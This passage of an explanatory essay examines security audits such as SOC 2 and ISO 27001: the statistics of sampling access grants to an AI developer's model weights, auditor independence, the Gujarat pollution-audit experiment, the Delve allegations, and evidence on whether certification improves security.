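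SOC 2 samples can be smaller. Linford & Co starts with 25 items when it expects no failures in a population of 250 or more. For a monthly control, it tests three months of the year and concludes that the control did not work if it finds any failure. If the company skipped the control in one month, there would be a one-in-four chance that the sample included that month. These are one firm's guidelines, which it says follow the AICPA's sampling guide. But in May 2026 the AICPA issued guidance warning accountants who review other firms' work about firms whose sample sizes, risk assessments and tests are identical from client to client, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Audits that don't take account of a client's own risks do not meet professional standards.

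### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor draws 25 of Developer B's 2,000 grants at random and finds that every one had proper approval. This is some evidence that the control works, but it doesn't show that all 2,000 grants were properly approved.

If a fraction p of all grants was improper, the chance that one randomly chosen grant was proper is 1 − p, and the chance that all n grants in the sample were proper is very nearly (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants to know how large p could be without making a clean sample implausible. Taking "implausible" to mean a chance below 5%, the auditor sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

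p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 25 this gives 11.3%, and for n = 60 it gives 4.9%. Auditors rarely calculate these limits themselves, since the AICPA's sampling guide has a table of them. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces that table. The "risk of overreliance" is the risk that the auditor trusts a control that fails more often than the auditor can tolerate.

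The 11.3% is an upper limit, not an estimate of the share of grants that were improper. If the true rate were above 11.3%, fewer than one in twenty random samples of 25 would contain no improper grants. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower, because that chance also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. For Developer B, a sample of 25 with no improper grants is compatible with more than 200 improper grants of access to model weights in one year.

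The table below combines the AICPA's limits with the chances of catching a problem at Developer B. The last column assumes that exactly one of the 2,000 grants was improper.

| Grants tested | 95% limit if the sample has no failures | 95% limit if it has one failure | Chance of catching at least one if 5% were improper | Chance of catching a single improper grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.7% | 72% | 1.25% |
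| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 95% | 3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 99% | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.4% | over 99.9% | 10% |

If 100 of the 2,000 grants (5%) were improper, that would suggest research heads were routinely ignoring the rule. A sample of 25 would catch at least one improper grant about 72% of the time, and a sample of 60 would do so about 95% of the time. If only one grant was improper, for example because a bribed administrator gave an outsider access one night, a sample of 25 would have a 1.25% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding that grant, the auditor would need to check 1,900 of the 2,000.

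The engineer's forgotten account on the training cluster is a similar case. If 200 people left Developer B during the year and the auditor checked 25 of them, she had a one in eight chance of being checked.

Sampling therefore gives good support to claims about routine, such as the claim that research heads nearly always approve access before anyone receives it. Even when done well, it gives almost no support to the claim that no unauthorised person received access, which matters most to someone worried about theft. Sampling suits controls whose failures are fairly common and do harm mainly as they add up, as when a payroll department mistypes one payslip in fifty, whereas a single failure of access control can be enough for someone to steal a model's weights.

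Sampling is also less suited to weights than to invoices, for two reasons. First, GAO has auditors select items for control tests without regard to their value or other special features, so a grant to read an obsolete model counts the same as a grant to copy the newest one. A SOC 2 auditor could check every grant of the dangerous kind and sample the rest, which seems a sensible thing for Developer B's customers to ask for. Second, GAO finds the 90% confidence level acceptable partly because a financial auditor has other evidence, including direct checks on the figures in the accounts. If the test of invoice approvals misleads the auditor, a check of the invoices themselves may still reveal the error. A SOC 2 auditor has no closing balance to check, and inspecting the weights at the end of the year would not show whether a thief had copied them.

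The chance of passing a faulty control also depends on what auditors do after finding a failure. If Linford & Co finds one failure among its 25 items, it extends the sample to 40. A second failure takes the sample to 60, and after a third the firm concludes that the control did not work. This gives the control up to three chances to pass. A control that fails one time in ten would pass a single sample of 25 with no failures about 7% of the time, but would pass the whole sequence about 12% of the time. Each stopping point looks reasonable on its own, since at the 90% confidence level the table that McGraw Hill reproduces gives upper limits on the failure rate of 8.8% for no failures in 25, 9.4% for one in 40 and 8.7% for two in 60. GAO tells its auditors not to enlarge a failed sample and judge it by the same tables, and generally to consult a sampling specialist before enlarging it.

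### Testing every record with software

Because a sample of 25 is so likely to miss the one bad grant, an auditor might want to check all 2,000. Software makes this feasible. Clients used to send their auditors dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Tools now connect to a client's systems and automatically pull the evidence into a central dashboard, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. At Developer B, a program could take every grant in the storage system's log, look for a ticket with the same person and files, and compare the times. It would list each grant that had no ticket, was approved too late, or was approved by the person who requested it.

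For this question, the program works much better than sampling. It would almost certainly flag the single unapproved grant, while the sample of 25 had a 1.25% chance of including it. It can also run every night, so the company learns of the problem the next morning instead of months later, when the auditor arrives, and nobody chooses which records to hand over.

But the program can check only the records it receives. If an administrator can copy the weights without going through the system that writes the log, the copy leaves no entry to check. Records will also be missing if an old storage server was never connected to the tool, or if logging stopped for a weekend during a migration. The dashboard would still show that 2,000 out of 2,000 access grants had proper approval. An intruder skilled enough to reach the weights may also be able to delete log entries, which is a reason to keep the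 logs where the storage system's administrators cannot alter them.

To test whether an access log is complete, an auditor can get the list of accounts that currently have access directly from the storage system and trace each one back to the log. An account without an entry shows that the log is incomplete. This check misses access that someone granted and then removed before the auditor obtained the list. To detect that, the auditor would need another source, such as network records of large transfers, and some assurance that the people who might tamper with one source could not tamper with the other.

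The program also can't show whether an approval was wise. It can confirm that a research head approved the request, but a careless click and a careful decision leave identical records. Someone still has to take a few cases and ask whether the person needed the weights they requested. The Journal of Accountancy warns that a rushed or overly automated report may rely too heavily on inquiry for whatever the tool does not cover. Using software to count the approvals and spending the time saved on judging them would work better than either method alone, though firms can also use the tools just to finish sooner.

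### Exceptions, management's response and the opinion

An *exception* is a tested instance in which a control did not work as described. Suppose Developer B's auditor tests 60 grants of access and finds two that the research head approved the day after access began. The auditor first finds out why, because a late approval might suggest that the research head was on holiday without a deputy or that they consider the rule a nuisance, and these are different problems. The auditor may then test more grants or look for another control that limits the harm.

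Such a *compensating* control has to be precise enough to address the risk. Developer B might point to its quarterly review, in which managers check everyone's access and remove whatever has no justification. That would be enough for access to the office printer, but it hardly helps for model weights, because the review could come three months after the grant and someone can copy the files much faster than that. The fact that nobody misused the two grants doesn't settle the matter either, because the PCAOB has auditors judge a weakness by what could reasonably have happened.

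The auditor lists each exception in the report next to the test that revealed it. Management usually adds a response, for instance that both researchers were entitled to the access and that every research head now has a deputy. This response is the company's own statement, and SOC 2 auditors do not normally test it. Similarly, under AS 2201, an auditor disclaims any opinion on what management reports about corrections it made after the date of its assessment. The auditor can check in next year's audit whether the deputies do their job.

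After weighing all the results and getting management to confirm in writing what it told them, the auditor chooses one of four outcomes. One is a clean opinion, formally called *unqualified*.

| Outcome | When the auditor gives it | Example at Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified opinion | The controls met the criteria in all material respects | Two late approvals in 60, both for people entitled to access |
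| Qualified opinion | There was a serious problem in one area | Research heads ignored the approval rule for half the year, but other controls worked |
| Adverse opinion | Serious problems affected the system as a whole | Dozens of people shared one administrator password for every system |
| Disclaimer of opinion | The auditor could not get enough evidence | The company had deleted most of the year's logs |

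A report can contain exceptions and still be clean, because the opinion concerns whether the controls together gave reasonable assurance that the company would keep its commitments. People who follow a rule thousands of times will occasionally forget it, and the PCAOB states that a control need not work every time to count as effective. A report with no exceptions is in some ways harder to interpret, because the company may be very disciplined or the auditor may have tested very little.

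An exception is more serious in a smaller sample. One failure in 25 items puts the 95% limit at 17.7%, while one in 100 puts it at 4.7%. Reports commonly give the sample size only where the auditor found an exception, so the reader of a report with no exceptions may not learn whether the auditor checked 25 grants or 200. The Journal of Accountancy advises companies to ask about sampling procedures before they hire an auditor, and customers could ask those companies the same question.

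### The two stages of an ISO audit

The two stages of an ISO/IEC 27001 audit only superficially resemble Type 1 and Type 2, in that the first concerns documents and readiness and the second concerns practice. A company can buy a Type 1 report and show it to customers, as METR did, but it gets no certificate after the first stage of an ISO audit and learns only whether it is ready for the second.

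In the second stage, the ISO auditor interviews staff, watches them work and samples records, much as a SOC 2 auditor would. The ISO auditor checks whether the management system works, including whether the company audits itself and corrects the problems it finds, but does not give an opinion that each control operated over a stated period. If the auditor found that research heads often ignored the approval rule, they would record a *nonconformity*. Developer B would have to correct a major nonconformity before receiving the certificate, but would only need an acceptable plan to correct a minor one. The certificate doesn't list nonconformities, so a reader who wants to know what went wrong during the year will find more in a Type 2 report, if the company lets them read it.

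### After the period ends

Auditors need time to finish their tests and write the report, so even a new Type 2 report covers a period that has already ended. OpenAI's latest report covers July 2025 to June 2026. A customer who reads it in December 2026 has no audit evidence about the five months since, and some of the records the auditors used for their opinion could be seventeen months old. The delay matters more for AI developers because their systems change quickly.

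The PCAOB has a procedure for financial auditors who face the same problem when they depend on a supplier's report. If a significant time has passed since the tests, the auditor asks what has changed at the supplier. The auditor then considers how long the gap is, how important the supplier's service is and whether errors have been found. If too much doubt remains, the auditor can seek details from the supplier, ask for further testing, or visit and do the testing in person. Few customers of an AI developer could insist on any of this. They can usually get a *bridge letter*, in which the company's management states that it knows of no material changes to its controls since the period ended. No auditor checks the letter, so the customer has to rely on the company's word for those months.

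In January, just after the audit period ends, Developer B moves its weights to a new storage cluster. Its report comes out in March with a clean opinion based entirely on the old cluster. The next report covers the new cluster but does not reach customers until the following spring, more than a year after the move. If Developer B left a gap between audit periods and started the next one in April, no auditor would give an opinion on the new cluster's first three months, when mistakes are probably most likely. Readers can find such gaps by comparing the dates on successive reports.

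## Who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor's work

Developer B's auditor decided how many access grants to test and whether two late approvals mattered. Another competent auditor could have made both decisions differently. Developer B chose this auditor, pays its fee, and will soon decide whether to hire it again.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent *in fact* if only the evidence influences the conclusion. This is a state of mind, so outsiders can't observe it. An auditor is independent *in appearance* if a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would not suspect any other influence. If the auditor's brother were Developer B's head of security, the auditor might still judge the company honestly, but customers could not know that and would be right to ignore the report.

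The AICPA's rules require both kinds of independence. They ban some relationships outright, so nobody has to prove that the relationship changed the auditor's opinion. An auditor may not own shares in the client, accept a fee that depends on the result, or run a control and then judge it. The rules do allow the client to pay the auditor an ordinary fee.

### How the fee can soften a finding

Competition on price can make an audit less thorough, even if no one offers a bribe. Suppose Developer B asks three firms for quotes. Its customers want a clean report, and most of them will never learn how many grants the auditor tested. A firm that plans to test 200 grants must charge more to cover the extra hours, so it is likely to lose the contract to a firm that plans to test 25.

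The winning firm then finds the two late approvals. The partner in charge can test more grants or accept management's explanation. Under a fixed fee, more testing means unpaid hours, a late report and an irritated client. Accepting the explanation avoids these problems for now, and next year's fee is another reason to accept it. Each such decision can seem reasonable to the partner, who after several years may also have come to like the security team and see problems from its point of view.

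Other companies notice which auditors are lenient. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out that a reputation for leniency helps an audit firm win new clients as well as keep old ones. A strict firm can therefore lose business even if none of its own clients complains.

The pressure is weaker when the company wants to know how secure it is. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, says in the Journal of Accountancy that companies serious about security treat findings as a chance to improve. Developer B would lose a great deal if someone stole its weights, so it has its own reason to hire a thorough auditor. But many companies buy a SOC 2 report because a contract requires one, and they prefer the cheapest acceptable report.

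### Licences, peer review and lawsuits

American state law allows only licensed accountants to perform SOC 2 examinations, as Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA explains in the Journal of Accountancy. A state board can discipline a firm that breaks professional standards or revoke its licence, but only if the board learns of the problem, and a customer reading a finished report can rarely tell if the auditor skipped the work behind it.

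*Peer review* is meant to find such cases. About every three years, another accounting firm examines how the audit firm controls the quality of its work and reads the files of some of its engagements. The outcome is a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. SOC2Auditors, an anonymous guide for buyers, notes that a firm whose own latest rating is below a pass can't review others. The firm under review ordinarily chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as the auditor. The reviewer also works from the audit file, not the client's systems, so if a client gave the auditor a forged access log, the reviewer would see the same forged log.

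State oversight of peer review is uneven but seems to be growing in New York. The state's education department, which also oversees accountants, reports that its peer review committee referred significantly more cases for discipline in 2025, after rule changes gave it more tools (NYSED 2026). The committee also complained that information in the AICPA's peer review database was late and sometimes wrong, which is a problem for customers trying to check an auditor's record.

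Lawsuits restrain auditors less than they may seem to. Many American courts allow negligence suits only by the client and a limited group of others whom the auditor expected to rely on the report. The people with most to fear from a stolen model may never have been the developer's customers or seen the report. Contracts also often cap the damages. The plaintiff must show that a proper audit would have prevented the loss, which is hard when even an auditor who sampled honestly would probably have missed a single improper grant of access.

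### Accreditation of ISO certification bodies

For ISO certificates, the main check on the auditor is accreditation. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. A certification body may not help a client build the system it will certify, and the people who carry out an audit may not decide whether to certify the client.

ISO/IEC 27006 adds requirements for information security audits. It gives a starting figure for the length of an audit, based largely on how many people work within the scope, and the certification body must justify any departure from it. This limits how far certification bodies can undercut each other by doing less work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the corresponding requirements for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and requires auditors to be competent in AI.

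An accreditation body's assessors read a certification body's files and watch some of its audits, so they can see things that a peer reviewer of accountants would not. But the certification body pays for its accreditation, and the client still chooses and pays the certification body. Accreditation is also generally voluntary. An unaccredited body can issue a certificate that looks much the same, and a reader has to look for the accreditation mark to tell the difference.

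### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under existing safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

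These rules did not keep auditors honest. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees for the textile plants that made up most of the sample, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported. The three-year limit made little difference, since the next auditor would also want the plant's business.

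The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat visits *back-checks*.
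- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that their work might be checked. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% there. A report in that band shows compliance without being good enough to attract attention.

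Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firms reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

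Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and in the year before the study it had disconnected about a tenth of the plants from a utility.

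This is strong evidence that incentives affect what auditors report. It is less clear which incentive caused the effect, because the researchers introduced all the changes together except the accuracy bonus, which they added later. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For instance, a plant could top up an auditor's fixed fee with a secret payment if nobody repeated the measurements. Back-checks, in turn, would have less effect on an auditor whose next job depended on being lenient.

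The regulator later adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, reports that in January 2015 Gujarat introduced random allocation, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with prompting the reform.

Parts of a security audit would be easy to back-check. A second auditor could draw a fresh sample of Developer B's 2,000 access grants and compare the failure rate with the first auditor's, because the logs would still exist, unlike smoke from a chimney. Judgements would be harder to check, such as whether a weak control was serious enough for a qualified opinion, because two honest auditors may disagree. Another difference is that Gujarat's regulator punished polluters, whereas no regulator routinely acts on the exceptions in a SOC 2 report.

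### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous customer of Delve, a startup whose software helps companies prepare for audits, alleged that Delve supplied fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms then signed them with little or no checking (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The market the customer described was much like Gujarat's.

According to the post, Delve first offered a SOC 2 report for $15,000. After the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the software and both audits had cost nothing to provide, that price would have left $30 an hour for the penetration testers. DeepDelver says the test never took place, although the customer's public security page listed one. The post also says that this page was ready to publish before the customer had done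 any work, and that the software offered finished minutes for board meetings that had never happened.

Some of the evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet that led to hundreds of clients' reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports an analysis that found nearly identical standard text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical mistakes. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the auditor's conclusions were word for word the same, with the same word missing from one sentence. DeepDelver also alleged that conclusions existed before the audit periods had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence for access reviews or logging.

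Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies all of this. Delve says it does not issue reports and that licensed auditors independently test the controls and write the final opinions. It says customers may bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve describes the board minutes as templates for customers to edit, and says reports naturally resemble each other when many companies adopt the same controls.

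The similar wording is weaker evidence than the figure of 493 makes it seem, because auditors' opinions follow standard forms and small companies that rent the same cloud services may well have the same controls. The repeated mistakes show that people copied text without reading it closely, but a firm could do that and still test the controls. If all 259 conclusions were identical, however, none of those companies received a qualified opinion, which is surprising for so many young companies. The allegation about timing is more serious. An auditor can't know in March whether a control will keep working until June, so a conclusion written in March could only be a draft, and someone would have to be ready to change it. Delve says it provides a draft report and the auditors do their testing afterwards. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the auditors did that testing, which only their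 working papers could show.

In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers and said the company had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits to all active customers and halting automation that interacts with audit work. He also said an attacker had posed as a customer and stolen the data to use in a smear campaign. That may be true, but it would not make the reports more reliable.

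Infinity Compliance (2026), citing the Economic Times, reports that Delve and its backer Y Combinator have since parted ways. No court or regulator appears to have publicly ruled on whether the reports were false.

### The AICPA's warnings and its instructions to reviewers

The AICPA was worried about cheap, fast reports before the Delve post appeared. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy described dozens of software vendors, some of which promised a SOC 2 report within weeks or even hours. Most of the new vendors are not accounting firms and can't sign an opinion, so some refer clients to networks of small firms that can sign one. Such a vendor can bring an auditor hundreds of clients and later take them all away, so an auditor who might stand up to a single client would find it much harder to stand up to a vendor whose referrals provide most of the firm's income.

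The accountants quoted in the article come from established firms that lose business to cheaper rivals, so they have an interest in calling those rivals careless. Vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Pawlicki says that most companies hire credible auditors, and blames vendors who allegedly promise clean opinions and accountants who sign reports on audits they did not perform.

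In April 2026 the AICPA issued guidance on auditors' business arrangements with tool vendors. AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) warns that these arrangements can seriously threaten compliance with the profession's code of conduct. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* tells auditors to look closely at contract terms. Terms that let a vendor control the auditor's judgement or access to evidence are a particular concern, as is financial dependence on the vendor. The Journal of Accountancy also reports that the AICPA clarified its independence rules for attestation work, effective 15 June 2026.

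The AICPA then changed how peer reviewers deal with SOC 2. In a May 2026 alert, described in the Journal of Accountancy, it told them that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer should ask how the firm uses outside software and whether its timetables are realistic. If the answers are worrying, the reviewer may pull several files, often about five from different partners, and compare them with each other and with earlier years' reports. If the files are copies of each other, the firm may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review finished audits. Since June, AICPA staff have planned to contact review teams before those teams examine a firm that does SOC 2 work. In some cases an expert also checks the peer reviewer's conclusions.

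Comparing five files should work very well against a firm that copies every report, because any five would match. It would work less well against a firm that cuts corners on only one client in twenty, because five files picked at random would include a bad audit only about 23% of the time. The new instructions also do nothing about firms that never enrol in peer review. Pawlicki says that licensed accountants who sign fraudulent reports without enrolling are breaking state law, as are people who falsely claim a licence, but it is up to the states to find them.

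### Auditors of AI developers

An auditor of an AI developer's safety practices would face similar pressures in a much smaller market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all able to measure smoke. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to be experts in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that auditors form consortia or use subcontractors because few organisations cover all four. Even METR, one of the best-known evaluators, is small. There are also few frontier developers, so an evaluator that displeased one could lose a large share of its potential work.

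Refusing the developer's money solves only part of this problem. METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. But an evaluator's reputation and research depend on seeing models that others can't. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. A developer that disliked a report could offer less access next time, which would hurt a nonprofit evaluator much as a lost fee hurts an accounting firm.

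Critics also question evaluators' motives. Several evaluation groups have roots in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do the most good and often think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of its donors fund both technical evaluation and advocacy for stricter AI laws. Opponents of those laws suspect that such evaluators want to find danger. Other critics think evaluators are too friendly with developers, because they share social circles and people move between evaluation groups and AI companies. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI before he led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

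Neither suspicion shows that any particular finding was wrong. People who take a risk seriously are also the most likely to learn how to test for it, and an evaluator can reduce the doubt by publishing its methods and deciding in advance what result would count as dangerous. But independence in appearance matters here too, and the accountants' rules offer little help with auditors who have strong beliefs about whether the client's product should exist, because those rules deal mainly with money, jobs and family ties.

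### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine them or bar them from that work. It gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies, so audit firms can't threaten its income. Under the proposal, the government would give final approval to the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want funders to pay for independent studies of audit quality, which could include back-checks like Gujarat's.

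PCAOB inspectors reported that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, and the Journal of Accountancy reports a further significant fall in 2025. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. Some of the improvement may reflect a change in what inspectors looked for. Still, these are serious failure rates for a mature profession more than twenty years after the reform.

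The main objection to an overseer is that too few people are qualified to staff it. Its inspectors would have to understand AI evaluation at least as well as the auditors, and they would come from the same small group of experts. It would also depend on political support. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although that provision did not become law. Still, I think an overseer that repeated a few audits each year would be worth having even before it could inspect every firm.

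### Standards boards, pooled payment and cooling-off periods

A standards board for AI audits would decide what auditors must examine and how much evidence they need. Without common rules, a developer can choose the auditor whose methods suit it best, and readers can't compare the results. Choosing who writes the rules is difficult because developers and auditors know the subject best but also have the most to gain from easy requirements. A board that excluded them might demand tests that don't work, and one that moved slowly could keep requiring methods designed for older models. Starting with rules about access and reporting seems safer than starting with rules about particular tests, which would probably go out of date sooner.

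Pooled payment would apply the Gujarat system to AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the auditor and set the fee. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't settle on pooled payment. Of the four remedies, pooled payment has the best experimental support, but random assignment achieves little when only two or three organisations can do the audits. A developer might also have good reason to refuse an auditor whose own security is weak. Whoever ran the fund would become the obvious target for lobbying.

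A similar plan failed politically in finance. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, because issuers were choosing and paying the agencies that rated them. The final law instead required a study and left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which did not adopt the plan. Developers are unlikely to give up the choice of auditor voluntarily, so pooled payment would probably need a law.

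Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. An auditor who hopes for a job at Developer B next year has a reason to be lenient now, and one who left Developer B last year may be judging former colleagues or their own work. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions. These would again reduce the supply of auditors, since many of the people who know how to examine a frontier developer learned it by working at one. A ban limited to the person's former employer would keep most of the benefit and reduce the supply less, because someone who had just left Developer B could still audit Developer A.

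## Whether certified organisations are more secure

Even an honest audit that tests plenty of records doesn't show whether certified companies suffer fewer break-ins than similar companies without a certificate. Nobody appears to have published a good study of this for SOC 2. There is little research on ISO/IEC 27001, and its results are mixed. Some cheaper or narrower schemes have better data, but several of the figures come from organisations that run or promote the scheme.

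### What a fair comparison would need

A count of breaches at certified companies means little without a count of the same kind of breach, over the same period, at uncertified companies that attackers find about as attractive. Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, so the two groups probably differ even before certification.

Certified companies can have fewer breaches than uncertified ones even if certification doesn't improve security, because careful companies may be more likely to get certified. Suppose careful companies have a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, careless ones have a 6% chance, and certification changes neither figure. If 80% of certified companies are careful but only 40% of uncertified ones are, the certified group will have a breach rate of 2.8% and the uncertified group 4.4%. A promoter could truthfully advertise that certified companies have a 36% lower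 breach rate, even though certification didn't prevent any breaches.

Selection can also make certification look less effective than it is. Companies gain more from a certificate when customers have reason to doubt their security, and some seek one because they have just had a breach. Others need one because they hold a lot of other people's data, which also attracts thieves. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* found that large American companies were more likely to have a SOC audit if they managed data for corporate customers.

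Differences in size also make certified and uncertified companies hard to compare. Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies of security measures and real incidents. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in criminal abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A comparison of small certified companies with large uncertified ones would therefore mostly measure the effect of size.

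The breach records are poor too. An audited company probably keeps better logs, so it may notice intrusions that another company would miss. Companies also often announce a breach without saying how it happened. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) reports that only 24% of American breach notices in the first half of 2026 gave details of the method of attack. Without those details, a researcher can't tell whether the attacker came in through a system that the auditor had examined.

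Selection matters less to a customer choosing between two suppliers than to a government that wants to make certification compulsory. The customer can use a certificate that shows which companies are careful, even if the audit improved nothing. The government needs to know whether the audit itself improves security, because a certificate that every company must hold no longer shows which ones are careful.

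### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

Schoenfeld's research, among the first systematic work on SOC audits, found that about 29% of S&P 500 companies had one, and that having one was associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees. The figures cover SOC audits in general, including those that concern customers' financial reporting, and Schoenfeld did not compare breach rates. The figures show that companies value the audits, but a supplier would pay for a report that won contracts even if it did not make a break-in less likely.

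A good study of whether certified companies are more secure would be hard to do. If 1% of uncertified companies had a serious breach each year and certification halved that, a researcher would need roughly 4,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year's data. About 145 companies in the S&P 500 have SOC audits. The researcher would also need the audit reports, which are mostly confidential, to find out what each audit covered and whether the opinion was clean.

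The closest work on ISO/IEC 27001 concerns electricity grid operators in Norway. According to a summary from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, certification had a significant positive effect on the technical security of small operators. The result was inconclusive for medium-sized operators and suggested a negative effect for large ones. This pattern might arise because large operators have more systems that can fall outside the certificate's scope, or it might be due to chance, since Norway has few large operators. The work measured technical security, which should affect the risk of a breach, rather than the number of breaches.

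Several researchers have instead studied how share prices respond to certification, with conflicting results. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* reports that prices rose after 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification. Malliouris and Simpson, in *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), found that prices fell after ISO 27001 certification but rose after certification under Cyber Essentials, a simpler British scheme. Share prices reveal little about security in any case, because investors also care about what a certificate costs and how many contracts it brings in.

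A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major data breaches. Every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the sample can't show whether certification makes one less likely. If ten of the 40 were certified, for example, that could be a good or bad record, depending on how many comparable certified organisations had no breach.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

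Cyber Essentials is much smaller than a SOC 2 audit and covers five areas of technical controls. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. The British government supports the scheme and requires the certificate for some of its contracts.

Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports, citing Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that in 2022 organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than those with the same policy but no certificate. In a later speech, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister raised the figure to 92% and said that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improved security. The scheme's official page, the UK government's *Cyber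 Essentials scheme*, also gives the figure as 92%.

Insurance claims are a good measure because a claim usually means somebody lost money. Comparing holders of the same policy also removes some differences between the groups. But neither percentage comes with the number of organisations or claims behind it, or with any adjustment for size or industry. Certificate holders are also unusual, since just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

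Pye Tait Consulting warns that certificate holders may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure", and its survey supports this. Current and former holders rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of ten, against 3.7 for organisations that had never held a certificate. Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the same controls without the scheme. They may be overestimating themselves, but if they are right, the certificate did little to protect them and most of the 80% is due to selection.

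Selection alone could produce a gap that large. Suppose careful organisations had a 1% chance of a claim and careless ones 10%, and that 95% of certificate holders were careful, against 30% of other organisations. Certificate holders would then have a claim rate of 1.45%, which is 80% lower than the 7.3% rate among the others. But this requires careless organisations to be ten times as likely to have a claim as careful ones, so even the sceptical explanation implies that ordinary precautions can matter a great deal. The percentages are therefore decent evidence that a certificate holder is a better risk for an insurer, but much weaker evidence that getting the certificate made it one.

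The scheme's supporters also cite a simulation in which its controls stopped nearly all attacks over the internet. The simulation used four imaginary companies and 200 randomly chosen vulnerabilities, 137 of which could affect at least one of the companies. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137, assuming the companies installed security updates promptly. Woods and Seymour explain that real results would be worse because many companies don't install updates promptly, and attackers pick the vulnerabilities that work best rather than picking at random.

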